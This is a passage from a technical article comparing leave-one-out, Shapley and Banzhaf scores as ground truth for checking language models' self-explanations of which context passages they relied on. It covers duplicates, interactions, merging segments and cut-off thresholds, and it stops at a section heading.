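The axioms so far don't connect the weights for three segments with those for four. Dubey and colleagues connect them by defining each rule once for an unlimited supply of players, only finitely many of whom matter in any game. For context segments, this means that adding a null segment must not change the other scores.

Suppose a context contains A, B and C, and a researcher adds D, which is null. Each set S of other segments now splits into two, S and S ∪ {D}, and a segment's marginal contribution to both is the same as it was to S. For the score to stay the same, the two new weights must add up to the old one:

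pₛ for n segments = pₛ for n + 1 segments + pₛ₊₁ for n + 1 segments

Now let αₘ be the weight of the full set of other segments when there are m of them. The equation gives all other weights by repeated subtraction. For example, a set that lacks exactly one of the m other segments has the weight αₘ₋₁ − αₘ. None of the weights can be negative, so the sequence α₀, α₁, α₂ and so on can never rise, its successive differences can never rise either, and the same holds for the differences of those differences. By a classical theorem, a sequence that starts at 1 and has this property consists of the moments of exactly one probability distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. This means that αₘ is the average of tᵐ when t is drawn from that distribution. The subtractions then become factors of 1 − t, which gives the formula

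pₛ = ∫ tˢ(1 − t)ⁿ⁻ˢ⁻¹ dξ(t)

where ξ is the distribution of t and the integral runs from 0 to 1. Each distribution gives one semivalue, and each semivalue that works for contexts of any length comes from one distribution.

The requirement that null segments change nothing excludes some rules that are possible for a fixed n. With three segments, for example, a rule could put all its weight on contexts that contain exactly one of the other two. The formula excludes this rule because it gives those contexts a total weight equal to the average of 2t(1 − t), which is at most 1/2.

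### Leave-one-out, Banzhaf and Shapley as choices of t

The number t can be read as the probability that each of the other n − 1 segments is present, independently of the rest. Then tˢ(1 − t)ⁿ⁻ˢ⁻¹ is the probability that exactly the segments in S are present. One can therefore compute any of these scores by drawing t from its distribution, keeping each other segment with probability t, measuring how much adding i changes v, and averaging the results.

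Leave-one-out, Banzhaf and Shapley scores differ only in the distribution of t:

- If t is always 1, all the other segments are always present. The only set with any weight is N \ {i}, and the result is the leave-one-out score.
- If t is always 1/2, every set has the weight (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹, which gives the Banzhaf value. Haimanko (2017), in *The Banzhaf Value and General Semivalues for Differentiable Mixed Games*, defines it in this way, as the expected contribution to a group that each other player joins with probability 1/2.
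- If t is uniform between 0 and 1, the integral is s!(n − s − 1)!/n!, which is the Shapley weight.

Drawing t uniformly is equivalent to averaging over the orders in Shapley's definition. If each segment arrives at an independent, uniformly random time between 0 and 1, all orders of arrival are equally likely. When segment i arrives at time t, each other segment has already arrived with probability t.

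The average of t is 1/2 for both Shapley and Banzhaf. But Shapley draws t at random and uses the same draw for all the other segments, so it produces nearly full and nearly empty contexts more often than Banzhaf does. With two segments, there is only one other segment, so only the average of t matters and the two values are equal.

The film example can be worked out for any t. Passage A changes the answer if C is present and B is absent, which has the probability t(1 − t). Passage C changes it if at least one of A and B is present, which has the probability 1 − (1 − t)², or 2t − t². Setting t to 1 or 1/2, or averaging over all t, gives the scores under each rule:

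| Rule | A | B | C | D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Banzhaf | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 5/4 |

Banzhaf gives A the highest score of any rule in this family because t(1 − t) is largest at t = 1/2. At t = 0, the rule tests each passage on its own, and all four score zero because no single passage is enough for the answer.

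Li and colleagues describe other choices of t. Weighted Banzhaf values fix t at some number between 0 and 1, and Beta Shapley values draw it from a beta distribution. A researcher who wants to stay close to the original prompt but still detect some redundancy could set t to 0.9, which would give A a score of 0.09 and C a score of 0.99. *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026), which studies image classifiers, warns against going too far in either direction. A rule that puts most of its weight on large contexts can miss a feature that helps only in small ones, while a rule that favours small contexts can miss the harm that a feature does in the complete image.

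### Weights by context size

The total weight on each size of context shows these differences more directly than the weight on each individual set. With four segments, a segment can join zero, one, two or three others:

| Other segments present | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of such sets | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Banzhaf | 1/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 |

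Shapley and Banzhaf differ more as the number of segments grows. With ten segments, contexts that contain three to six of the other nine get 82% of the weight under Banzhaf and 40% under Shapley. The complete context, which the model answered from, enters a segment's score only through the comparison that adds the segment to all nine others. Leave-one-out uses only this comparison, while Shapley and Banzhaf each give it the same weight as the comparison that adds the segment to an empty context.

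### Which rule satisfies which axiom

All three rules are semivalues, so they share the axioms in the first five rows of this table. They also satisfy the dummy axiom, since the average of a constant contribution is that constant.

| Axiom or property | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity | yes | yes | yes |
| Symmetry | yes | yes | yes |
| Monotonicity | yes | yes | yes |
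| Projection | yes | yes | yes |
| Null segment | yes | yes | yes |
| Efficiency | no | yes | no |
| Merging | no | no | yes |
| Only null segments score zero, if v is monotone | no | yes | yes |

Shapley is the only efficient semivalue. To see why, add up the scores of all segments and look at how often the value of one set T appears in the sum. Let T have k segments, where k is at least 1 and less than n. Each of its k members has a marginal contribution that ends at T, which adds pₖ₋₁v(T) to the sum. Each of the n − k segments outside T has one that starts from T, which subtracts pₖv(T). Efficiency allows only v(N) and v(∅) to remain, so the terms with v(T) must cancel:

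k pₖ₋₁ = (n − k) pₖ

This equation holds exactly when contexts with k − 1 other segments have the same total weight as contexts with k. Efficiency therefore requires every context size to have the same total weight, which is the weighting in the Shapley row of the table of weights.

A rule that is not efficient can still give the right sum in a particular case. The leave-one-out scores in the film example happen to add up to 1, as efficiency requires. In a simple counterexample from Naudot and colleagues, an answer needs both of two segments. Removing either one loses the whole answer, so each scores 1 and the sum is 2 instead of 1.

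The merging row follows from Casajus's theorem that only the Banzhaf value satisfies both the dummy axiom and the merging property. Leave-one-out and Shapley satisfy the dummy axiom, so neither has the merging property. Shapley scores can therefore depend on whether the researcher splits a text into sentences or paragraphs, as a calculation with repeated passages will show.

The last row matters when a researcher uses a score of zero as evidence that a model's attribution is false. Under the null-segment axiom, a segment without influence scores zero, but the researcher needs the converse, that a segment with a score of zero has no influence. For Shapley and Banzhaf, the converse holds if v is monotone. Every marginal contribution is then zero or positive, and every set has a positive weight, so the average can be zero only if every contribution is zero. The converse fails for leave-one-out,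 which gives passage A a score of zero although A is not a null segment.

If v is not monotone, a Shapley or Banzhaf value of zero is ambiguous too. Suppose either of two passages alone leads the model to its answer, but both together make it refuse to answer. Adding either passage raises v by 1 when the context is empty and lowers it by 1 when the other passage is present, so its Shapley and Banzhaf values are both zero. Its leave-one-out score is −1, which at least shows that it has an effect.

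### Additivity does not mean an additive model

Shapley's additivity axiom is a requirement on the scoring rule. A rule is additive if, for any value functions v and w, its scores for v + w are the sums of its scores for v and for w. A value function is itself called additive if it has no interactions, as in the projection axiom. The additivity axiom doesn't require this of v, so Shapley values also make sense for a model in which the effects of the segments don't add up.

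The term "additive" is confusing because it can also refer to efficiency. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) introduces the Shapley value as a way of "additively attributing value among players", which concerns how one total is divided. The paper's additivity axiom, a page later, concerns two different value functions.

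The film example is far from additive. A alone and C alone are both worth 0, but together they are worth 1. The additivity axiom still applies, and it even offers a way to compute the scores. Any value function is a sum of simple pieces, each of which is a multiple of a function that equals 1 when all the segments in a certain group are present and 0 otherwise. The film example has three such pieces:

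v = [A and C present] + [B and C present] − [A, B and C present]

The subtraction prevents double counting when all three passages are present. Apart from single-segment groups, which do not occur here, every piece of this kind is a pure interaction. Each member of a group of g segments gets 1 from leave-one-out, 1/g from Shapley and 1/2ᵍ⁻¹ from Banzhaf, and segments outside the group get 0. For passage A, the pieces add up as follows:

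| Piece | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C present | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B and C present | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minus: A, B and C present | −1 | −1/3 | −1/4 |
| Score of A | 0 | 1/6 | 1/4 |

These scores are the same as before, so interactions in a model do not violate additivity, but they make a single number per segment a less complete description of v. Whether a rule should be additive is a separate question, and Li and colleagues are among those who doubt that it should.

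Naudot and colleagues set linearity aside in their work on language models because they never combine value functions. That is reasonable for computing scores, since the formula needs only one v. But anyone who chooses the Shapley value because it is the only rule that satisfies certain axioms still needs additivity or a substitute, because efficiency, symmetry and the null-segment axiom alone do not determine the scores. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, proved that for a given v, the axioms need to hold only for value functions built by adding and subtracting the "subgames" of v. A subgame is v with some segments permanently absent. In the film example, it is the same question asked with fewer passages. Neyman also showed that a condition called strong positivity can replace additivity.

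## Segments that repeat each other

In the film example, passages A and B both name the director, so the model can do without either one. A simpler case shows how the three rules treat such copies. Suppose a context has k segments and each is enough on its own to produce the answer. Then

v(S) = 1 if S contains at least one segment, and v(∅) = 0.

A segment raises v only if it joins the empty set, because otherwise a copy is already there. The three scores follow from this:

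- Under leave-one-out, every copy scores 0 if there are two or more, because the model still gives its answer when any one of them is missing.
- In the Shapley orderings, whichever copy comes first gets the whole value of 1. Each copy comes first in one kth of the orders, so each scores 1/k.
- Banzhaf averages over the 2ᵏ⁻¹ sets of other segments. Only the empty set gives a contribution of 1, so each copy scores 1/2ᵏ⁻¹.

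| Copies | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf | Sum of Banzhaf scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 |

The Shapley scores always add up to 1, as the efficiency axiom requires. The Banzhaf scores add up to less and less as the number of copies grows, because each of the other segments is present half the time, so a copy is rarely the only one present.

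### What happens to a fixed threshold

With the cut-off of 0.05 from *MaxShapley*, a copy stops counting as an influence at two copies under leave-one-out, six under Banzhaf (where each scores 1/32) and 21 under Shapley. With a cut-off of 0.2, the numbers are two, four and six. Adding another copy to the context can therefore make a correct self-explanation that names one of the copies false, even if the model processes the text just as before.

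One could instead compare each score with the highest score in the context. This works if the context contains only copies, since they all tie, but it works less well in the film example, where the answer also needs passage C, which gives the birthplace. If k passages name the director, each scores 1/(k(k + 1)) under Shapley and 1/2ᵏ under Banzhaf, while C scores k/(k + 1) and 1 − 1/2ᵏ. With four such passages, each gets 1/20 under Shapley and 1/16 under Banzhaf, about a fifteenth of C's score in both cases, even though the answer needs the director's name as much as the birthplace.

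*Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber, 2026) derives the same fractions for training data. Here the segments are training examples, and v is the accuracy of a model trained on them. The examples form clusters, and one example from a cluster is enough for the model to classify all test cases of that kind. If a cluster of n examples adds u to the accuracy, each example scores u/n under Shapley and u/2ⁿ⁻¹ under Banzhaf, regardless of the other clusters. Leave-one-out gives a non-zero score only to an example that is alone in its cluster.

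These scores can rank segments misleadingly when some repeat each other. Suppose one fact contributes 0.8 to v and appears in four passages, while another contributes 0.2 and appears in one. Under Shapley, the four passages score 0.2 each, the same as the single passage. Under Banzhaf, they score 0.1 each, half as much as the single passage, although their fact contributes four times as much.

Brajovic and colleagues found signs of this problem when they used Banzhaf values to decide which training examples to discard. Discarding the lowest-scoring examples first can remove every member of a large cluster. With only 5% of the data left, this method gave lower accuracy than random selection on four of six datasets. Once more than half of the image dataset CIFAR-10 was gone, Banzhaf values estimated from 10,000 trained models did worse than values estimated from 1,000. Using more models should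 make the estimates more accurate, so noise probably doesn't explain this. A list of the top-scoring passages in a context could likewise leave out every copy of an important fact.

### How the text is cut up

Whether a context contains copies at all depends on how the researcher divides it. Suppose three sentences each state the answer, and the first two stand in the same paragraph. The researcher could score the three sentences separately or join the first two into one segment. Joining them leaves two copies instead of three:

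| Rule | First two, summed | First two, joined | Third, before | Third, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Banzhaf | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The Banzhaf scores of the pair add up to the score of the joined segment, as the merging property requires. This holds for any v. Take two segments i and j and a set S of the others. Banzhaf gives equal weight to the case where i joins S alone and the case where i joins S together with j, and it does the same for j. The two scores therefore add up to the average over all S of

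½[v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] + ½[v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {j})] + ½[v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)] + ½[v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i})]

The terms with only i or only j cancel, leaving v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S), the marginal contribution of the joined segment. Shapley gives the two cases different weights for most sets, so the terms do not cancel.

The merging property covers only the two segments that the researcher joins, so other segments' scores can still change. When the first two sentences are merged, the unchanged third sentence's Banzhaf score doubles from 1/4 to 1/2, and its Shapley value rises from 1/3 to 1/2. With a cut-off of 0.3, Banzhaf would count the third sentence as an influence only after the merge. The scores rise because merging eliminates the ablations that kept one of the first two sentences and removed the other, and in those ablations the third sentence added nothing.

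The property also fails for three segments joined at once. The three separate Banzhaf scores add up to 3/4, but a single segment with all three sentences scores 1. Joining the sentences in two steps also gives 1, and the merging property holds at each step, but the first step raises the third sentence's score by 1/4. The Banzhaf score of a paragraph with more than two sentences can therefore differ from the sum of its sentences' scores.

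Leave-one-out scores change most abruptly when repeated sentences are merged into one segment. Each of the three sentences scores 0 on its own, and the segment that contains all of them scores 1. If a document states a fact twice and no other document mentions it, removing one sentence at a time gives the document no credit, while removing the whole document gives it full credit. A study should therefore divide the context into the same units that the self-explanation names, although this doesn't solve the problem when the copies are in different documents.

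### Cloned agents, copied sentences and copied features

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) tests leave-one-out on language-model agents instead of passages. Three agents worked on separate parts of a medical question, and a model graded their combined answer against a list of weighted criteria. Over 50 cases, the leave-one-out ranking of the agents had a correlation of 0.575 with the exact Shapley ranking, where 1 is full agreement. The leave-one-out scores differed from the Shapley values by a total of 15.08 points. When every agent was duplicated, the correlation fell to 0 and the difference rose to 21.18 points.

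This fall follows almost directly from how leave-one-out scores are calculated. If the clones are identical, removing one agent never changes the grade, so every agent scores 0 and the agents cannot be ranked. In the paper's extreme case, three agents give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points, and each has a Shapley value of 14/3 but a leave-one-out score of 0. Jiang and colleagues also used Shapley values as the correct answer, so their experiment measures how far the two rules disagree but cannot show which is right.

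In one of the paper's cases without clones, the three agents had Shapley values of 3, 11 and 0 but leave-one-out scores of 0, 8 and 0. If the third agent never contributed anything, the second must have earned all 14 points alone, and the first must have earned 6 points that the second also earned. The first agent therefore seems to have been redundant although nobody had planted a copy, even though the paper presents this case as a failure of leave-one-out "even without redundancy".

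In an example from *Shapley Context Pruning*, the question is what the current standard dose of a painkiller is and who issued it. Of the ten sentences to be scored, two give the dose and two others name the medical officer. These four scored between −0.1 and 0.1 under leave-one-out, the same range as irrelevant sentences about hallway lights and stock limits, but their Shapley values were between 0.5 and 0.8. A sentence that no other sentence repeated, which said that the old dose no longer applied, scored 1.2 under leave-one-out and 1.3 under Shapley.

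The researchers built this example to make leave-one-out fail and took v from a small network they had trained, so the example does not show how an answering model would behave. On ordinary benchmarks, the choice of rule made little difference. On HotpotQA, the chance that a supporting sentence ranked above an irrelevant one was 78.4% under Shapley and 77.9% under leave-one-out. On MS MARCO, a collection of search questions, it was 77.3% under both. Copies may be too rare among the supporting sentences in these benchmarks to affect the average.

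Real copies may also split the credit unevenly. In *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) copied the inputs of classifiers that detect malicious software. SHAP is a tool that computes Shapley values for a model's input features, such as statistics about the bytes in a file. The paper proves that when m features carry the same information, each gets 1/m of the credit, even if the classifier uses only one of them. The proof applies to a version of SHAP that estimates missing features from those present, so any one copy reveals the others.

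Adding one exact copy of each of 20 features cut the total credit of the originals from 4.08 to 2.06, without changing the classifier's accuracy. The loss of 49.5% is close to the 50% expected from the proof. More copies did not dilute the credit much further. As the number of added copies rose to 100, the average loss was 44.6% for one type of classifier, LightGBM, and 37.9% for another, XGBoost, where the median loss was 28.9%. Some groups of features in XGBoost lost more than 80% of their credit, while others briefly gained credit.

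Mohseni and colleagues explain that these tree-based classifiers use only a few of the copies. This implies that they retrained the classifiers with the copies included, although the paper describes the classifiers as fixed. The experiment may therefore have changed the model as well as the scores. Pasting a passage into a prompt twice does not retrain a language model, but the model may still rely more on the copy that comes first or has the clearest wording. The fractions 1/k and 1/2ᵏ⁻¹ apply only if every copy is fully sufficient on its own.

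### Whether zero is the right score

The argument for a score of zero is that the answer did not depend on either copy alone. If a newspaper retracts the review in passage A, a user may want to know whether the model's answer still stands. It does, because the festival programme in passage B also names the director, and A's leave-one-out score of 0 reflects this. A positive score could lead the user to doubt an answer that would have been the same without the review.

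*Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (You, 2026) makes a similar objection to Shapley values. It examines which models an organisation could retire without losing anything. In one example, two models have identical outputs, and either is enough for a system to score 1. This is the duplicate case with k = 2, so each model has a Shapley value of 1/2, although the other could fully replace it. The paper concludes that Shapley values are designed to share rewards fairly and cannot detect redundancy.

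The paper proposes a measure that is zero if a weighted mix of the other models can reproduce a model's behaviour. Two identical models both score zero because each can reproduce the other. But an organisation that retired both because of these scores would have no copy left. Each zero is correct only while the other model remains, and the same is true of leave-one-out scores.

When two passages each state the answer, "none" is a poor self-explanation. Leave-one-out gives both a score of 0, so "none" is the only answer to "RELIED ON:" that avoids a false attribution by this measure. But a user would take "none" to mean that the model already knew the answer. If the model did not know it, removing both passages removes the answer.

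Some attribution methods rely on the same inference as that user. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) extends AttriBoT, which estimates leave-one-out scores, to separate the influence of the context from that of the model's stored knowledge. If no segment has a positive score, the extended method attributes everything to stored knowledge. It could do so even for a fact that the model had never seen before, if the context contains two copies of it.

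The two sides are arguing about different claims. The answer did not depend on A or B individually, but it did depend on the two together, so "none" is false. Leave-one-out scores are therefore a sound ground truth for claims about one passage with the rest in place, but zero scores for every passage don't show that the context had no influence. Treating them as proof of no influence would also create a bad incentive, because a model could avoid false attributions by never mentioning a fact that appears twice.

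Shapley and Banzhaf avoid this mistake by giving both copies positive scores. But a score of 1/2 for each passage does not show whether either was enough alone or both were necessary. When the passages repeat each other, the most accurate self-explanation would be "A or B, either of which was enough", but a plain list of sources cannot express that.

### Removing the copies together

Leave-one-out can detect copies if the researcher removes them as a group. The score of a group G is the amount by which v falls when all of its segments are missing:

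v(N) − v(N \ G)

In the film example, passages A and B each score 0 alone but 1 as a group. The group's score is the leave-one-out score of A and B joined into one segment.

*One Fact, Many Places* (2026) shows how much this can matter in long documents that combine text and images. The researchers masked the region that a benchmark listed as the source of an answer, and then masked every region that contained the same fact. On 81 inputs, between 40% and 55% of the originally correct answers survived the first test but not the second. In these cases, masking only the listed region would have missed the model's dependence on the fact. The share may be higher among answers that used the fact, because the total also includes answers that did not need it and survived both tests.

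Group removal takes many runs if the researcher does not know which segments are copies. The 98-sentence context about Antarctica has 4,753 pairs of sentences and 152,096 groups of three, and testing every pair would still miss a fact that appears three times. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce the n runs needed to remove each of n segments in turn. Its faster estimates do not help find the copies, because even their exact leave-one-out scores are zero.

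A large group can also get credit that belongs to one of its members. In the film example, removing A and C removes the answer, but so does removing C alone. A group is therefore informative only if no smaller group within it has the same effect. Two groups here meet that condition, C alone and the pair A and B. The self-explanation "A and C" includes a member of each, while "C" omits the second group.

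A researcher can reduce the computation needed by first searching for passages that state the same fact and then removing only those groups. The search is easy for exact copies and harder for paraphrases. It can also miss passages that look different but lead to the same answer, such as one that gives a person's birthplace and another that names the hospital where she was born.

Another option is to run the model once with no context. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) compares the probability of a fixed answer under the full context with its probability under an empty one, and measures the largest drop from removing any single chunk. The paper uses these figures to find unsupported statements, but they could also reveal chunks that repeat each other. If removing all the context makes the answer much less likely but removing any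 single chunk has little effect, some chunks probably overlap. The extra run does not identify which chunks overlap, and it can mislead if the model refuses to answer without context.

A third method removes segments one after another and puts a segment back only if the answer changes. In the film example, removing A doesn't change the answer, so A stays out. Removing B then changes the answer, so B goes back. C also goes back, and D stays out. The result is B and C, after only one run per segment. But if the researcher tests B before A, the result is A and C. The method finds one set of segments that is enough for the answer, so using that set as the only ground truth would wrongly reject a self-explanation that names the other set.

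## Segments that need or oppose each other, and scores for groups

Some segments are useful only together, unlike copies, which can replace each other. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that has to say who is taller, Alice or Charlie. One passage states that Alice is taller than Bob, and another that Bob is taller than Charlie. The model needs both to work out that Alice is taller than Charlie.

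More generally, suppose that k segments produce the answer only if all of them are present. This is a pure interaction, so each segment scores 1 under leave-one-out, 1/k under Shapley and 1/2ᵏ⁻¹ under Banzhaf, as before. Under Shapley, the last segment in each order gets the whole value of 1, and each segment is last in 1/k of the orders. Under Banzhaf, a segment raises v only when it joins the set of all the others, which is one of 2ᵏ⁻¹ possible sets.

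The Shapley and Banzhaf scores are exactly those of k duplicates:

| Segments | Leave-one-out, any one is enough | Leave-one-out, all are necessary | Shapley, both cases | Banzhaf, both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1/6 | 1/32 |

Long chains of reasoning therefore have the same problem with thresholds as repeated facts. If an answer needs six passages and the cut-off is 0.05, none of them counts as an influence under Banzhaf. A model that listed all six would be marked as making six false attributions, even though removing any one passage would make its answer fail. Leave-one-out works better here. Its scores add up to k when there are k necessary passages, which would be awkward for dividing a payment among the sources, but suits a self-explanation that names all k, because it makes k separate claims and each is true.

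Wang and colleagues regard the low Shapley scores as a kind of noise. In the height example, the passage about Bob and Charlie gets full credit if it comes second and none if it comes first, so its average is half. TracLLM therefore averages only the largest 20% of a passage's marginal contributions. With exact values, each necessary passage then scores 1, as long as there are no more than five. In a test with five planted documents, the change raised both precision (the share of reported passages that were planted) and recall (the share of planted passages that the method reported) from 0.78 to 0.90.

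The change has two drawbacks. Up to five duplicates also score 1 each, so the score still does not distinguish duplicates from necessary passages. And if v is noisy, an irrelevant passage tends to get a positive score, because its largest contributions are the ones with the largest upward errors.

### Why two rules cannot tell "either" from "both"

The match between the two cases follows from the symmetry of the Shapley and Banzhaf weights. Marichal, Kojadinovic and Fujimoto, in *Axiomatic characterizations of generalized values*, define the dual of a value function as

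v*(S) = v(N) − v(N \ S)

The dual of v gives each set of segments S the amount by which v falls when S is missing from the full context. If any one of k segments is enough for the answer, v falls only when all k are missing. The dual of "any one is enough" is therefore "all are necessary", and vice versa.

A rule is self-dual if it always gives v and v* the same scores. The proof for Shapley and Banzhaf uses the probability t with which each other segment is present:

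1. When segment i joins a set S, v* rises by v(N \ S) − v(N \ (S ∪ {i})). This is the marginal contribution of i in v to all the other segments that are not in S.
2. Each comparison in v* is therefore a comparison in v with the present and absent segments exchanged.
3. If the other segments are present with probability t in v*, they are present with probability 1 − t in the matching comparison in v.
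4. Banzhaf always sets t to 1/2, which equals 1 − t. Shapley draws t uniformly between 0 and 1, and 1 − t then has the same distribution. Neither score changes.

Leave-one-out sets t to 1, and its mirror image, which tests each segment on its own, sets t to 0. With two segments, a rule gives each one a score equal to the average of t if both are necessary, and 1 minus that average if either is enough. The scores in these two cases differ unless the average is 1/2. At t = 0.9, each segment scores 0.9 if both are necessary and 0.1 if either is enough.

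Self-duality also applies to the film example, in which the model needed passage C, which gave the birthplace, and either A or B, which both named the director. Suppose instead that A names the director, B gives her birthplace, and C states that the film's director was born in Bergen. The model now answers "Bergen" if it has either C or both A and B. This is the dual of the original example, so the Shapley values of A, B and C are still 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, and the Banzhaf values 1/4, 1/4 and 3/4.

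But C has a very different role here. In the original example, the model needed C, but C was useless alone. Here C is enough alone, and the model can answer without it. The claim "C alone was enough" is therefore false in the first context and true in the second, and no threshold on Shapley or Banzhaf scores can separate the two cases. Leave-one-out gives C a score of 1 in the original and 0 here, but it also gives A and B zero here, so its scores don't show that the context produced the answer at all.

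### Segments that cancel each other out

A passage that argues against the answer is easy to score if it always lowers v by the same amount, but two passages whose effects cancel are harder to score.

Suppose a customer asks how much it costs to send a parcel and mentions that the base price is 50 euros. One passage describes a 10-euro surcharge, and another describes a 10-euro discount. The model answers "50 euros" with both passages or neither, "60 euros" with only the surcharge, and "40 euros" with only the discount. So v is 1 with both passages or neither, and 0 with only one.

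Leave-one-out gives each passage a score of 1. Shapley and Banzhaf average this with the −1 from adding the passage to an empty context, so each passage scores 0. Any rule that satisfies efficiency and symmetry gives the same scores, because v(N) − v(∅) is 0 and the two passages must share it equally. Such a rule would therefore mark a self-explanation that names the surcharge and the discount as unfaithful. This seems wrong, since a customer who learned that the discount had expired would need a new answer.

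Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, describe a similar pattern in the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". A classifier rated the sentence as positive, but the rating became negative when the researchers masked "never". Methods that score one word at a time gave "never" and "fails" each a positive score, even though the praise comes from the two words together.

### Scores for pairs and larger groups

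A score for the pair can separate all these cases. For two segments i and j and no others, it is

v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅)

The interaction score for two segments is the effect of adding both minus the effects of adding each one alone. It is zero if the segments do not interact.

| Two segments | Leave-one-out, each | Shapley and Banzhaf, each | Pair score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 1/2 | −1 |
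| Both are necessary | 1 | 1/2 | +1 |
| The answer appears with neither or both | 1 | 0 | +2 |

In a longer context, the pair score can depend on which other segments are present. For any set S of the others, let

Δ(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

The Banzhaf interaction index is the plain average of Δ(S) over all 2ⁿ⁻² sets. The Shapley interaction index gives every set size the same total weight, as the Shapley value does for single segments:

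Shapley(i, j) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × Δ(S)

In the original film example, A and B have a pair score of −1 if C is present and 0 if it is absent, so both indices are −1/2. A and C have a pair score of +1 if B is absent and 0 if it is present, so both indices are +1/2, and the same holds for B and C. Every pair that includes D, the passage about the car park, scores 0. The signs show that A and B can replace each other and that each works together with C. A faithful self-explanation could express this as "C, together with A or B". In the altered example, where C states the answer outright, all three signs reverse.

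For a larger group G, the same idea gives an alternating sum over its subgroups L, as Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, define it:

Δ(S) = Σ (−1)^(|G| − |L|) × v(S ∪ L)

The score for the largest group alone may again not distinguish segments that can replace each other from segments that are all needed. With three segments, the three-way score is 1 both when any one is enough and when all three are necessary. The index for each pair is −1/2 in the first case and +1/2 in the second.

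An interaction index measures what a group adds beyond its parts. A self-explanation that names several passages may instead be claiming that the whole group mattered. Marichal and colleagues extend semivalues to such claims by adding all members of a group at once and averaging the change in v over sets of the remaining segments. In the original film example, this gives:

| Group | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
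|---|---|---|---|

| A and B | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A and C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The group "A and C" scores 1 under every rule, because adding both passages always changes the outcome from failure to success. This supports "A and C" as a complete explanation, but "B and C" has the same scores. Group scores also don't show how the members work together. A pair of duplicates and a pair of necessary passages each have a group score of 1 when no other passage matters, so only the interaction index distinguishes them.

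### What each rule leaves out

One formula shows which interactions reach each single-segment score. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, write the value function as a sum over all sets T of segments:

v(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| × F(T)

The sign is positive if S contains an even number of the segments in T, and negative if it contains an odd number. The Fourier coefficient F(T) measures how strongly v follows this pattern of signs. It equals the average of v(S) times the sign for S, taken over all 2ⁿ ablations.

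Adding segment i reverses the sign of each pattern whose set T contains i and leaves the others unchanged. Its marginal contribution is therefore −2 times the sum of those signed terms. Now let each other segment be present with probability t. Each other member of T then multiplies the average sign by 1 − 2t, because it reverses the sign with probability t. For any semivalue, this gives

score(i) = −2 × Σ F(T) × average of (1 − 2t)^(|T| − 1)

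where the sum runs over all sets T that contain i. The three rules follow from their values of t:

- Banzhaf(i) = −2F({i}), because 1 − 2t is zero and every term with more than one segment disappears.
- Shapley(i) = −2 × Σ F(T)/|T|, summed only over sets T of odd size that contain i. For sets of even size, positive and negative values of 1 − 2t cancel.
- LOO(i) = 2 × Σ (−1)^|T| × F(T), summed over all sets T that contain i.

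The table lists the factor by which each rule multiplies F(T):

| Size of T | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | −2 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| Shapley | −2 | 0 | −2/3 | 0 |
| Banzhaf | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The coefficients for pairs explain the earlier results. "Either is enough" and "both are necessary" have the same single-segment coefficients, −1/4 for each segment, but the pair's coefficient is −1/4 in the first case and +1/4 in the second. Shapley and Banzhaf scores don't depend on the pair's coefficient. In the parcel example, the single-segment coefficients are zero and the pair's coefficient is +1/2, so only the leave-one-out scores are nonzero.

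Shapley and Banzhaf scores give different weights to interactions among three or more segments. Suppose there are three segments, and an answer appears when exactly one or all three are present, but not when none or two are. Each segment then scores 1/3 under Shapley and 0 under Banzhaf.

Leave-one-out includes interactions of every size but adds them into one number, so they can cancel. With two duplicates, the single-segment term contributes 1/2 and the pair term contributes −1/2, which produces the misleading zero.

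The coefficients also show how much of a model's behaviour single-segment scores can describe at most. Across all ablations, the variance of v is the sum of F(T)² over all non-empty sets T. The terms for single segments make up 11/15 (73%) of this sum in the film example, two thirds for a pair of duplicates or a pair of necessary passages, and none in the parcel example.

### Finding interactions in long contexts

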